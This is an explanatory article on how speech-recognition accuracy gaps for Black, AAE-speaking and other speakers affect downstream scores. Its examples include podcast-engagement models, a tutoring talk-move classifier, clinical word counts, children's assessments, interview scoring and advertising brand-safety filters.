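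Public audits can prompt AI providers to narrow their error gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which providers did so after an independent audit made the gaps public. The study itself examined what companies tell investors. Firms that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

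The researchers used language models to classify 1,901 incidents involving AI and the risks that the responsible companies described in their filings. For half of the incidents, the company's filings did not mention the type of risk involved, either before or after the event. One of the incidents was the 2019 test of five companies' speech recognisers. None of the five disclosed the risk of unequal performance between groups before or after the results came out.

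Microsoft warned investors in August 2018 that its datasets might "contain biased information". Allmendinger and colleagues classify this as a discrimination risk, a separate type in their scheme. They also stress that a missing disclosure doesn't mean a company broke the law, because a harm to customers may be too small to matter to investors.

These filings therefore don't reliably show whether a company tests its recogniser on different groups. A company can run such tests without telling investors, or disclose the risk without publishing any results. A podcaster would need the error rates for the version of the recogniser that the platform currently uses.

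## Spotify's study of which podcasts keep listeners

Reddy and colleagues compared the language of 5,371 podcasts with the share of new listeners who stayed for at least five minutes. Their best model could tell the top quarter of podcasts from the bottom quarter with 81% accuracy. They raised the question of racial and gender disparities, but they worked largely from automatic transcripts and had no information about the speakers' race, gender or dialect, so they couldn't measure whether the transcripts or the predictions were less accurate for some groups. Researchers who have since built similar models don't appear to have measured this either.

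### How the team measured engagement

The episodes came from a collection of more than 100,000 that Spotify released to researchers in 2020, with transcripts from Google's commercial recogniser. The collection's creators reported a WER of 18%, averaged over all speakers. Harris and colleagues later found large differences in error rate between dialects in podcasts that Spotify had released. They tested other recognisers, though, so their results can't show whose words Google's system got wrong.

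Reddy and colleagues kept only the most-streamed episode of each show, so that shows with hundreds of episodes wouldn't dominate the results. They left out episodes that were shorter than ten minutes, had few streams or weren't in English. They also cut every transcript off at ten minutes, because longer texts differ from shorter ones in ways that have nothing to do with style. Listeners who left before the five-minute mark never heard the second half of that text.

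The team measured success by stream rate rather than by the number of streams, which would have been simpler but depends heavily on how famous the host is and how often Spotify recommends the show. Whether someone keeps listening for five minutes is more likely to depend on the content. The team calculated the rate from listening up to December 2020. The newest episode was from February 2020, so every episode had been available for several months.

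The stream rate counts only first-time listeners, because people who already know a show may keep listening out of habit. The team defined first-time listeners as people who had not played any other episode of the show for more than five minutes, so someone who had given up on an earlier episode after three minutes still counted as new.

Popular shows had slightly lower stream rates (a rank correlation of −0.12). The researchers suggest that a famous podcast attracts many people who soon find it isn't for them, while listeners to an obscure one may have gone looking for it. Some differences in language between podcasts with high and low stream rates could therefore have reflected popularity. To avoid this, the team divided the podcasts into four equal groups by popularity and compared the top and bottom quarters by stream rate within each group. Each of these quarters contained about 335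 podcasts.

### Varied but mainstream language

The team measured about 30 features of the transcripts, the audio and the descriptions that podcasters write for their shows and episodes. Many came from advice blogs for podcasters. With that many comparisons, one or two would probably pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the team counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. These were some of the results:

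| Feature | Podcasts with high engagement | Popularity groups with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary in the transcript | more varied | 4 of 4 |
| Distinctiveness of the transcript | less distinctive | 4 of 4 |
| Reading grade of the transcript | higher | 3 of 4 |
| Strongly positive sentences | more | 3 of 4 |
| Strongly negative sentences | fewer | 3 of 4 |
| Interjections such as "oh" and "cool" | fewer | 4 of 4 |
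| Swearing | less | 4 of 4 |
| Filler words | fewer | 1 of 4 |
| Speed of speech | faster | 4 of 4 |
| Match between description and transcript | closer | 4 of 4 |

Successful podcasts had a more varied vocabulary but less distinctive language, which sounds contradictory. The two measures compare an episode's words with different things. Variety is the entropy of the words within the episode,

variety = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

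where p(w) is the share of the episode's words that are w, and the sum covers every different word. An episode that used only four words, all equally often, would score 2. If one of the four made up half the text, another a quarter and the other two an eighth each, it would score 1.75.

Distinctiveness depends on how common the words are in all the podcasts together. For a sample of 1,000 words from an episode, the team in effect calculated

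distinctiveness = −(1/1000) × Σ log₂ q(wᵢ)

where q(wᵢ) is the share of all words in the collection that are the same as the sample's i-th word. An episode gets a high score if it keeps using words that other podcasters rarely use. A host can therefore have a wide vocabulary and a low distinctiveness score by using many different words that are all fairly common. Reddy and Jones (2021), in *Podcast Language and Engagement*, a summary for Spotify, point out that this contradicts the usual advice to develop a distinctive voice.

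If most podcasts in a collection are in mainstream English, words that are common only in another dialect will raise a show's distinctiveness score, even in a perfect transcript. The team didn't test whether this happened.

The reading grade estimates the school year in which a student could read a text. The researchers used one formula based on the length of words and sentences, and another that uses a word list to measure how difficult the words are. Both were developed for writing, and the researchers advise caution in applying them to speech. In an automatic transcript, sentence length also depends on where the software puts the full stops.

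The team measured sentiment by counting words from a list of 14,182 that other researchers had labelled with emotions, and by using a Google program to score whole sentences from −1 to +1. Podcasts with high engagement were generally more positive. Among the most popular shows, however, fear was associated with high engagement in one comparison, which the researchers attribute to the success of crime podcasts.

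Speaking fast also contradicts the common advice on blogs that beginners should slow down. The results supported other advice, such as writing a description that fits the episode. The team measured this fit by comparing the words in the description with those in the first ten minutes of the transcript, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere.

The researchers knew that transcription errors limited what they could measure. They wanted to analyse grammatical structure, but the software made too many mistakes on the automatic transcripts, so they counted parts of speech instead. Language models such as BERT also did poorly at matching descriptions to transcripts, "possibly because of speech recognition errors". The researchers tried to write their own lists of swear words and fillers but found this too prone to human bias, so they instead used groups of words that a program had found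 to occur together. One group of "fillers" included "yeah" and "gonna" but also "exactly" and "feel".

All of these are correlations. Faster speech may keep people listening, or experienced hosts may both speak faster and make better shows. The subject of a podcast could also explain some of the differences. Outside the most popular group, shows about investing, careers and health tended to have high engagement, and the researchers note that some of the grammatical features were associated with particular subjects.

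### Telling the best quarter from the worst

The team then trained models to predict whether a podcast belonged to the top or the bottom quarter by stream rate. It combined the four popularity groups and tested each model on podcasts that it hadn't used to train that model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simplest model used only the style features. Another used the frequencies of single words and pairs of words. The most accurate was BERT, a language model from Google that had already learned from a large amount of text and that the team trained further for this task. These were the shares of correct predictions:

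| Model | Description only | Transcript only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style features | 66.5% | 69.2% | 71.5% |
| Words and word pairs | 75.4% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| BERT | 77.3% | 78.5% | 80.5% |

The text of a podcast evidently contains a good deal of information about whether new listeners will stay. Style features were about as useful as subject matter; a model that used only the podcasts' topics was right 72.4% of the time. Among the transcripts' style features, reading grade and parts of speech mattered most. Accuracy from the transcript alone fell from 69.2% to 65.0% without reading grade, and to 65.2% without parts of speech.

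But the 81% accuracy comes from an easier version of the task, which leaves out the middle half of the podcasts. When the team included them and had the models separate the better half from the worse half, accuracy fell to 68.2% for BERT and 63.3% for the style features. A platform that scored every new episode would face this harder task, and even BERT would put nearly one podcast in three in the wrong half.

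BERT predicted engagement almost as well from the descriptions, which people write, as from the transcripts. Adding the transcript to the description improved its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. A platform could therefore avoid transcription errors by using only descriptions, and lose little accuracy on average. In a model that uses both texts, these errors could still do harm, because the model could rely heavily on the transcript for a particular episode.

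Overall accuracy also can't show whether a model works equally well for everyone. Suppose that nine podcasts in ten had hosts who spoke mainstream English and that the model was right about 83% of them, but about only 58% of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be

0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 58% = 80.5%

which is exactly what the team reported for BERT. Nothing suggests that the real figures were like this, but the published result would look the same if they were.

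### The repeat on TED talks

The team repeated the analysis on 2,480 TED talks to see which results were specific to podcasts. People had transcribed the talks, so these transcripts should have contained far fewer errors than the podcast ones. TED doesn't publish stream rates, so the researchers used the share of a talk's views that led to a rating. They reasoned that leaving a rating, like listening for several minutes, is a sign of interest.

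As with the podcasts, talks with high engagement had a more varied vocabulary and less distinctive language in all four popularity groups. Other results reversed. High-engagement talks had lower reading grades in some of the groups, and their descriptions were shorter and matched the transcripts less closely. The talks' transcripts were already more than one grade level above the podcasts', so the researchers suggest that beyond a certain point audiences reward simplicity.

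BERT's advantage almost disappeared as well. It classified 71.9% of the talks correctly, compared with 71.2% for the style features. The researchers think this may be because TED talks vary less in subject than podcasts do.

Reading grade predicts engagement in opposite directions in the automatic transcripts of podcasts and the human transcripts of TED talks. This comparison can't show whether transcription errors are responsible, because the recordings differ in too many other ways. TED talks are rehearsed speeches by selected speakers, while many podcasts are unscripted conversations. Engagement is also measured differently, by viewers' ratings for the talks and by whether people keep listening for the podcasts. Reddy and colleagues say the two sets of data are not directly comparable. Isolating the effect of errors would take human and automatic transcripts of the same episodes, and the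 researchers list models using manual transcripts among the opportunities for future research.

Many TED talks, unlike the podcasts, already had labels for the speaker's race and gender. Reddy and colleagues cite *FairyTED* (Acharyya, Das and colleagues, 2019) as a source of their TED data. Acharyya, Das and colleagues had three crowd workers label the speaker in each of about 2,400 videos. They found that viewers rated men's talks "fascinating", "ingenious" and "jaw-dropping" more often than other speakers' talks, and "courageous" less often. They then built a model that predicts such ratings from the transcript and the number of views, and trained it so that its predictions would be similar if the speaker's race or gender had been different.

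With those labels, researchers could check whether an engagement model favours some groups of TED speakers. But people wrote the transcripts, so researchers couldn't use them to study speech recognition errors. The labels also record how the speakers looked or sounded to strangers, not how the speakers describe themselves. Some groups are small. *Fairness in Rating Prediction by Awareness of Verbal and Gesture Quality* (2020) counts 147 African American speakers in a set of 1,980 talks.

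The method in *FairyTED* would also need to change before anyone applied it to automatic transcripts. Acharyya and colleagues assume that race and gender can affect what speakers say and how viewers respond, and they treat the transcript as a record of what the speaker said. With an automatic transcript, race and gender could also affect how accurately the software recorded the words. A model that ignored this could treat recognition errors as differences in how people talk.

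### The impact statement

In an impact statement at the end of their paper, Reddy and colleagues warn that engagement data pooled from all listeners "may reflect the language preferences of the dominant community" and could be unfair to cultural and linguistic minorities. They write that their dataset "lacks self-identified labels on demographics and sociolinguistic identities". They suggest that future researchers collect such labels, for podcasts or other media, to study "disparities in automatic speech recognition performance by race or gender" and "whether engagement is biased towards certain dialects". As evidence of recognition disparities, they cite Koenecke and colleagues' test of five commercial systems and Tatman's study of YouTube captions.

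The warning about the dominant community concerns the stream rate itself. If most people who try a show speak mainstream English and some leave because they dislike the host's dialect, the stream rate can be low even if speakers of that dialect love the show. Better transcripts wouldn't change that, because recognition disparities affect the text from which a model predicts the stream rate, not the rate itself.

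The researchers measured neither problem. They mention recognition disparities only as something to study and do not claim that these disparities distort engagement scores. One could reasonably infer that a model could give worse predictions for speakers with worse transcripts, but the study does not show this.

In the statement, the researchers also advise care in using the results to run a recommendation system or guide podcasters. They studied only a few thousand podcasts, all from publishers that Spotify owned or operated, and they relied on automatic transcripts. They add that Spotify's interface and recommendations affect the stream rate, and that engagement is not a measure of quality. In their summary for Spotify, Reddy and Jones call for research on how language engages "different subcommunities of listeners", but they don't mention disparities in speech recognition.

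### Later engagement models

Since 2021, researchers have built engagement models with better language models and other kinds of data. Some avoided automatic transcripts because they expected errors. In *Computational Analysis of Speech Clarity Predicts Audience Engagement in TED Talks*, Segal, Lary and colleagues (2026) had a large language model rate the clarity and structure of 1,239 talks from their transcripts, 50 times each. Talks with higher clarity scores had more likes and views on YouTube. Together with factors such as length and topic, the scores explained 29% of the variation in likes.

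Segal and colleagues used TED's human transcripts because YouTube's automatic ones are "often incomplete or inaccurate" and clarity scores are sensitive to phrasing and to where sentences end. They didn't test how much automatic transcripts would have changed the scores. Most podcasts have no human transcript, so anyone applying the method to them would have to rely on automatic ones. The language model might then rate a speaker as unclear because the recogniser had garbled the words.

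In *How discourse concentration and content valence drive engagement with conversational content*, Miceli, Serafini and colleagues (2026) studied 401 episodes of the New York Times podcast The Daily. The newspaper produces the transcripts with speech recognition and has people check the spelling and speaker names. The researchers measured how much a few voices dominated each episode and compared this with the number of likes and comments on the podcast app Castbox. Positive episodes had more engagement when a few people did most of the talking, while negative episodes had more when the talking was spread more evenly. The average episode had only about nine likes and comments, so these results describe a tiny part of the audience. The study also covers a single show with checked transcripts, so it can't show how automatic transcripts affect scores for different hosts.

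*Dual-Model Prediction of Affective Engagement and Vocal Attractiveness from Speaker Expressiveness* (2026) describes a model of engagement with teaching videos that relied directly on automatic transcripts. The researchers transcribed Mandarin speech with a large version of Whisper, cut the text into two-second pieces and turned each piece into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. Two seconds of speech contain only a few words, so a single transcription error could change the meaning of a piece. The model also used other signals from the videos, which might make up for some of the errors.

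The closest any of these researchers came to comparing groups was a study of women and men. In *Influence of gender dimorphism on audience engagement in podcasts*, Sharma and Verbeke (2024) analysed 188 short TEDx talks, 112 by women and 76 by men. They used 152 features of the words and sound, such as how many fearful words a speaker used in the first quarter of a talk and how high the voice was, to predict the total number of likes and comments. A single model for all speakers explained 38% of the variation, after a correction for the number of features in it. Separate models explained 50% for women and 73% for men.

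This doesn't establish that engagement is easier to predict for men. Sharma and Verbeke selected the 29 features or combinations of features in the men's model from a much larger number, and the model was based on only 76 speakers. With so many features to choose from, some will fit a small group by chance, and the correction accounts only for the ones they kept. They don't appear to have tested the models on other talks or checked whether the transcripts were equally accurate for women and men. A difference in transcript accuracy could have contributed to the difference between the models. Women's and men's talks had about the same engagement on average.

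Other researchers have predicted engagement without transcripts. The models in *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) predict the chance that a viewer will watch for more than five seconds, a short-video counterpart of the stream rate. One of them uses the video's pictures, sound, title and description. *Understanding Virality* (2025) describes a model that predicts engagement with 11,000 YouTube Shorts from audio and visual features extracted by Google's Gemini.

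How much a model can learn from text alone also depends on what it has to predict. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used experiments in which a news site had shown readers different headlines for the same article. A language model picked the headline with more clicks 53.7% of the time when they just asked it, and 86.5% of the time after they trained it on the results of earlier experiments. Because the site assigned the headlines at random, they could attribute differences in clicks to the wording, which isn't possible with podcasts because they differ in many other ways. But when Jung and An tried to predict how long people watched short videos, no text-only model did much better than chance. This doesn't contradict Spotify's results, since the podcast models had up to ten minutes of speech to work with, but it is a reason not to assume that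 those results apply to video.

Researchers now have far more podcast transcripts than they did in 2021. In *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (2024), Litterer, Jurgens and Card released more than 1.1 million transcripts, covering most of the English-language podcasts publicly available in May and June 2020. A larger collection makes averages more precise, but it doesn't correct transcription errors that are more common for one group of speakers.

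In April 2024, Spotify also began adding chapters generated from transcripts to some episodes. *PODTILE* reports the share of listeners who played or scrolled through them. For less popular shows, this was almost 75% of the share for chapters written by podcasters, and for more popular shows it was about 53%. If transcription errors make some shows' chapters less useful, fewer listeners may use them, which would lower this figure. The paper compares shows by popularity but not by the race, gender or dialect of the speakers.

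## A tutoring tool in which transcription errors changed the scores

In a tool that scores how tutors talk, transcription errors nearly erased an advantage Black tutors had over white tutors. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found this in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria* by running a classifier on human and automatic transcripts of the same speech. The result is good evidence that an accuracy gap can change how two groups compare in a later score, though the study included only 26 tutors. Researchers who looked for a similar effect in automatically scored job interviews found no meaningful bias, so whether the gap carries over probably depends on how a system uses the transcript.

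### Counting talk moves

A non-profit uses the tool in its mathematics tutoring for low-income American schools. Students sit in a classroom in groups of two to five, and the tutor, a recent college graduate, joins online. OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 transcribes the session. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, then checks each of the tutor's utterances for one of six "talk moves", ways of getting students to explain their thinking and respond to one another.

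One of the moves is pressing for reasoning, as in "Why could I argue that the slope should be increasing?" If the recogniser dropped the word "why", the rest would look like a yes-or-no question, and the classifier might not count it.

Each tutor has a coach, who reviews recordings alongside charts of how often the tutor used each talk move. Only the coach sees the charts, which the organisation uses to help tutors improve, not to evaluate them. The counts can still affect teaching. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) reports that peer tutors who received automated feedback used more talk moves, and cites research linking the moves to student outcomes. It also cautions that a count shows only whether a move occurred, not how well the tutor made it.

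### Error rates for Black and white tutors

Ezema and colleagues first tested the recogniser on matched utterances from Black and white tutors. They matched on the tutors' pronouns, graduation year (a stand-in for age) and utterance length, much as Koenecke and colleagues had done in the 2019 test of five commercial systems. They also matched on background noise, which the earlier team had not done. This left 6,286 utterances from 18 Black tutors and the same number from 16 white tutors.

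The average word error rate was 48% for the Black tutors and 39% for the white tutors. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025), where the team works, described the recogniser as "24% less accurate" for Black speakers, but the 24% is the relative increase in word error rate.

Both rates are high partly because the utterances are short, at about three and a half seconds on average. If a tutor says only "yes" and Whisper adds four words, the WER for that utterance is 400%. To limit the influence of such cases, the team relied mainly on the match error rate, which also includes the insertions in the denominator:

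match error rate = (S + D + I) / (N + I)

The match error rate for the one-word example is 4/5, or 80%, and it can never exceed 100%. It averaged 31% for Black tutors and 24% for white tutors (p = 0.009). Whisper dropped and replaced significantly more of the Black tutors' words, but the difference in added words could have been due to chance.

The gap persisted when tutors said the same words. The team found 3,042 pairs of identical phrases, each two to nine words long, from Black and white tutors with the same pronouns, similar ages and similar background noise. They cut each phrase out of the recording before transcribing it so that the surrounding words couldn't affect Whisper's output. The match error rate was 46% for Black tutors and 41% for white tutors (p = 0.038).

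Ezema and colleagues conclude that the sound of the tutors' speech, more than its wording, caused the disparity. The Black tutors' wording was also slightly more predictable, as measured with the language model GPT-2. As in the 2019 test, though, comparing identical phrases can't rule out an effect of grammar, and the team didn't measure how much AAE the tutors spoke.

### The advantage that nearly vanished

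To find out whether the errors affected the talk-move counts, the team used 7,292 matched utterances that experts had already labelled from human transcripts. They came from 13 Black and 13 white tutors. The team ran the classifier on a human transcript and on Whisper's transcript of each utterance. These were the shares of utterances with a talk move:

| Source of the count | Black tutors | White tutors | Difference in points |
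|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27.1% | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Classifier, human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% | 3.3 |
| Classifier, automatic transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% | 0.4 |

With human transcripts, the classifier's counts were close to the experts' for both Black and white tutors. With automatic transcripts, it counted 53 fewer talk moves per 1,000 utterances for Black tutors and 24 fewer for white tutors.

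The team could detect the loss because it had the experts' labels and human transcripts as well as the final scores. Someone who checked only the final scores, 20.2% and 19.8%, might have concluded that the tool treated both groups equally. Equal average scores therefore don't prove that a system is free of carry-over.

The classifier also became less accurate. The team measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the classifier's detections that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that it detects:

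F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a tutor presses for reasoning ten times, and the classifier reports this move eight times, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, its recall is 6/10 and its F1 is 0.67. A perfect classifier would have an F1 of 1. Ezema and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the six moves and "none". When they switched from human to automatic transcripts, the average fell from 0.66 to 0.51 for Black tutors and from 0.64 to 0.54 for white tutors.

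### How strong the evidence is

The team fitted one statistical model to the results from human transcripts and another to those from automatic transcripts, and did not directly test whether switching to automatic transcripts hurt Black tutors more. The odds of a classification error were 1.31 times as high for Black tutors with human transcripts, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.17), and 1.50 times as high with automatic transcripts (p = 0.013). The two ratios are close, and the fact that only one is statistically significant doesn't show that they differ.

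The talk-move counts have the same weakness. The odds that the classifier would find a move were 1.56 times as high for Black tutors with human transcripts (p = 0.017) and 1.31 times as high with automatic ones (p = 0.126). The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the p-values, are about 1.1 to 2.2 and about 0.9 to 1.9, so they mostly overlap. The model adjusts for pronouns and differences between individual tutors, and its estimate of 1.31 suggests that Black tutors kept part of their advantage with automatic transcripts, whereas the raw percentages suggest that they lost nearly all of it.

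A direct test could still give a clear answer. Both sets of transcripts cover the same utterances, so one model could compare the two results for each utterance, which would largely cancel out differences between the tutors.

The difference the experts found between Black and white tutors was not statistically significant either (p = 0.091), so the study doesn't establish that Black tutors generally use more talk moves. This matters less for the finding about carry-over, which is about how these tutors' scores changed when only the transcript changed.

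The F1 scores are probably less reliable than they look. Three of the six moves each made up less than 1% of the labelled utterances, or about 20 examples of each per group. Averaging the F1 scores gives each of these rare moves as much weight as the thousands of utterances without any move, so a few mistakes can change the average.

The team also tested only one recogniser, Whisper large-v2, and one classifier. Ginjala and colleagues found a gap of only 0.8 points between Black and white speakers with the newer large-v3, but their speakers were reading prompts, which is much easier to transcribe than a tutoring session. The classifier judged each utterance alone, although versions that also use the surrounding conversation are more accurate and might recover some moves from context.

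A newer language model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports that some language models answered transcribed questions better than others, but transcription errors reduced their performance by similar amounts. A single wrong character could change a question's meaning, and a model can't easily recover a word that is missing from its input. The questions were in Korean and a synthetic voice read them, so the result may not hold for American tutors.

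### Two attempted repairs

Ezema and colleagues first tried to improve the recogniser by training Whisper further on about 8,000 utterances from Black tutors and as many from white tutors. On the talk-move sample, the WER fell from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors. The absolute gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 7, and the relative gap from 37% to 26%.

The classifier's F1 score rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for white tutors. The odds of a classification error were still 1.39 times as high for Black tutors, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The team doesn't report how many talk moves the classifier found after the repair, so it's unclear whether the Black tutors' advantage returned.

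The improvement may also be smaller for new tutors. The team kept the labelled utterances out of the training data but doesn't appear to have kept out other speech by the same people, so Whisper could have adapted partly to their individual voices.

The other attempt kept the recogniser unchanged and trained the classifier on both human and automatic transcripts, so that it would learn to handle transcription errors. On automatic transcripts, its F1 score rose only from 0.51 to 0.52 for Black tutors and fell from 0.54 to 0.51 for white tutors. The gap between the two groups narrowed mainly because the classifier got worse for white tutors.

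Ezema and colleagues recommend switching to the retrained recogniser and telling coaches that the feedback is less accurate for Black tutors. They also suggest charts that show the uncertainty in each count. They think the current harm is limited because coaches use the counts only to give advice, but they warn that similar tools could do more damage if an employer used them to make decisions.

### Emotional words in patients' speech

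The Axios news report *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) makes the broader claim that recognition errors can lead to biased hiring, grading or clinical records. Researchers have studied all three, with mixed results.

Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, examined conversations between nurses and patients at home in New York. They want to use such recordings to identify patients at risk, so they needed to know whether automatic transcripts preserve the relevant features of a patient's language. They had 860 utterances from five Black and five white patients transcribed by hand, then ran several recognisers on the same recordings. These were the median error rates:

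| System | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general version | 50% | 33% |
| Amazon, medical version | 54% | 37% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 75% | 72% |

The difference was statistically significant for both Amazon systems but not for Whisper, which was too inaccurate with both groups to be of much use.

The team then ran a program called LIWC on the human and Amazon transcripts. LIWC counts words in categories such as emotion, social life and time. For each category, the team calculated how far the automatic transcript had shifted the score:

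change = 100 × (score from automatic transcript − score from human transcript) / score from human transcript

If 4% of a patient's words were positive in the human transcript and 5% in the automatic one, the change would be +25%.

For Black patients, both Amazon systems distorted the emotion category more than any other. The general version inflated scores for positive and negative emotion more for Black patients than for white patients. It also lowered scores for negation, long words and references to the future, mostly for Black patients. The shifts in the social category, however, were slightly larger for white patients.

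These results show how transcription errors can alter the kind of word counts that Spotify's researchers used to study podcasts, but they are weak evidence of a racial difference. With five patients in each group, one unusual person could produce the difference, and Zolnoori and colleagues report no significance test for the word categories. Some of the errors were in identifying the speaker. In short utterances, the software often got the words right but assigned them to the wrong person, especially when people talked quickly or over each other. The team also did not test whether the altered counts would have changed a clinical record or a prediction about a patient.

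### Children's stories and job interviews

How much transcription errors affected the scores in an automated test for children depended on the scoring method. *An Equitable Framework for Automatically Assessing Children's Oral Narrative Language Abilities* (Johnson, Veeramani and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 184 children in the Atlanta area who listened to a story and retold it. Human examiners had given points for keywords in the right order and tense. The researchers divided the scores into five bands and tested whether software could put each child in the right one.

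They first tried a simple program that searched the transcript for close matches to the keywords. For the 116 children who spoke AAE, its accuracy fell from 87.9% with human transcripts to 84.4% with Whisper's. For the other 68, it rose from 88.2% to 89.7%. With Whisper's transcripts, the program put four more AAE speakers and one fewer of the other children in the wrong band. This is consistent with carry-over, but the numbers are small.

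A trained model based on BERT showed no such effect. For AAE speakers, its accuracy was 94.0% with human transcripts and 94.1% with Whisper's. For the other speakers, it was 99.2% with both. The model was still about 5 points less accurate for AAE speakers, but this gap also appeared with human transcripts, so better speech recognition would not have removed it. Whisper's error rates were similar for the two groups, at 26.8% and 25.4%, so there was little disparity to carry over into the scores.

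Some transcription errors could raise a score. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models* (Johnson, Chance and colleagues, 2023), a test of recognisers on children from the same area, Whisper nearly always rewrote one common feature of AAE grammar. When a child said "he didn't know what he want to buy", for example, Whisper would change "want" to "wants". A test that rewarded mainstream verb forms would then give the child credit for a word they hadn't said, and the transcript would mislead a teacher studying the child's own grammar.

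The strongest evidence that speech recognition bias does not automatically carry over into later measures comes from hiring. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) used two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed the interviews once by hand and four times with speech recognition, then used the different transcripts to train and test models that scored the answers. The commercial recognisers were biased in nearly all the comparisons by race, gender and whether English was the speaker's first language.

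The researchers checked the resulting scores for two kinds of bias. They checked whether the scores agreed less closely with human ratings for some groups than for others, and whether the average difference between groups was larger or smaller in the scores than in the human ratings, as seems to have happened with the tutoring classifier. They found no meaningful bias of either kind.

Several differences could explain why the tutors' scores changed and the interviewees' didn't. An interview answer usually contains many words, so a model can still assess it when some are missed, whereas a talk move may depend on one word in a short question. The tutoring classifier was also trained on human transcripts before being applied to automatic ones, while Hickman and colleagues trained models on automatic transcripts as well. This second explanation is weaker, because training the tutoring classifier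 on both kinds of transcript helped little. The recognisers and the sizes of their accuracy gaps also differed, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

Both studies used people's judgements as the standard, so if the interview raters had favoured one group, a model that reproduced their ratings would still have passed the test.

### The same words in different voices

Another way to isolate carry-over is to keep the words fixed and change only the voice. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) did this by using text-to-speech to read the same questions in American, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian accents. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the speech, and a question-answering system searched for documents and wrote a reply. The researchers also gave that system the original text to measure how well it worked without transcription errors. They found that systems that search in several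 steps can amplify those errors. But the study used only one synthetic voice per accent, and none represented AAE.

Errors can also influence people who read a transcript. *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 207 US crowdworkers watched talks by speakers with various accents, with either accurate or faulty subtitles. Subtitle errors lowered their ratings of both the speaker and the content. The drop was no larger for some accents than for others, but a group whose subtitles contained more errors could still receive lower ratings. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether viewers would have stopped watching.

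## Advertising filters and podcasts by Black creators

A standard keyword blocklist would have kept ads off 92% of podcast episodes from Urban One, a Black-owned American media company, compared with 63% for a general sample of podcasts. The figures come from a 2023 study by Urban One and Sounder, a company that sells a competing filter. The study describes one transcription error that raised a risk rating, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from such errors. Filters can also misclassify words that a recogniser got right, and many advertisers avoid topics that Black hosts discuss more often.

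### From transcript to advertising decision

Advertisers don't want their ads to run beside content that could embarrass them, such as hate speech or graphic violence. The industry calls avoiding the worst content "brand safety" and respecting each advertiser's own limits "brand suitability". Nobody can listen to every new podcast, so software transcribes the episodes and classifies the text. According to its help page *How does Brand Suitability work?*, the ad seller AudioGO does this for every new episode on its platform. PRX (2026), which distributes public media podcasts, announced in September that it was adopting a filter from the company Barometer. In December Barometer extended its filter to video podcasts, according to Podnews' *Barometer Teams Up with Flightcast to Redefine Video Ad Suitability* (2026).

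The simplest filter is a keyword blocklist. A program searches the transcript for listed words and, in the strictest version, excludes any episode that contains even one of them. Sounder's developers criticise this method in Triton Digital's *Best-in-Class AI/ML Model for Brand Suitability Has Arrived*, writing that some lists contain more than 8,000 words, including "pot" and "hood", which mostly exclude harmless talk about cooking and fashion. A list that includes "shooting" would also exclude an interview with a filmmaker who talks about shooting a film.

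A context model also uses the surrounding text. Developers train it on passages that people have labelled, and it then assigns an episode a risk level in each of several categories, such as obscenity or weapons. Triton Digital's *Access to a Brand Suitable Environment*, a sales brochure for Sounder's filter, gives the example of a conversation about LeBron James's shooting percentage, which the model labels as basketball and unrelated to weapons.

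The software analyses each episode before publication and tags it with the results. An advertiser might accept any amount of swearing but no more than medium risk in other categories, and the ad server inserts its ads only into episodes whose tags fit. If a transcription error gives an episode the wrong tag, the show can lose ads from the episode's first download onward.

### The Urban One and Sounder study

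Sounder and Urban One describe their study in Triton Digital's *Urban One and Sounder prove equitable AI/ML brand safety & Suitability*. They analysed four groups of podcasts: Urban One's own, a hand-picked selection by other Black creators, a random selection of other top podcasts by Black creators, and a random selection meant to represent podcasting in general. They report comparison figures only for Urban One and the general sample:

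| Share of episodes | Urban One | General sample |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded by a keyword blocklist | 92% | 63% |
| Flagged by Sounder's model | 10% | not reported |
| High-risk talk about sensitive social issues | 11% | 1% |
| Low-risk discussion of topics related to hate speech | 23% | 3% |

The 92% comes from the strictest kind of blocklist, in which a single listed word is enough. Under that rule, long episodes are more likely to fail. If listed words occur at random and an average episode contains m of them,

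share excluded = 1 − e^(−m)

If listed words were spread randomly across episodes, an average of one per episode would exclude 63% of episodes, and an average of two and a half would exclude 92%. Real words cluster by topic, so this is only a rough guide. Still, Urban One's episodes could produce the whole gap by containing two and a half times as many listed words, whether because of their subjects, slang or length. The case study doesn't give episode lengths or include the blocklist. It claims that requiring more than one listed word would make no difference, but provides no figures.

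There is no general figure for Sounder's model to compare with the 10%, so it is unclear whether the model treats Black creators more evenly. Its risk ratings suggest that a gap remains. An advertiser that refused only high-risk talk about social issues would avoid 11% of Urban One's episodes, compared with 1% of the general sample. That gap is smaller than the blocklist's in percentage points (10 versus 29) but much larger as a ratio (11 versus 1.5).

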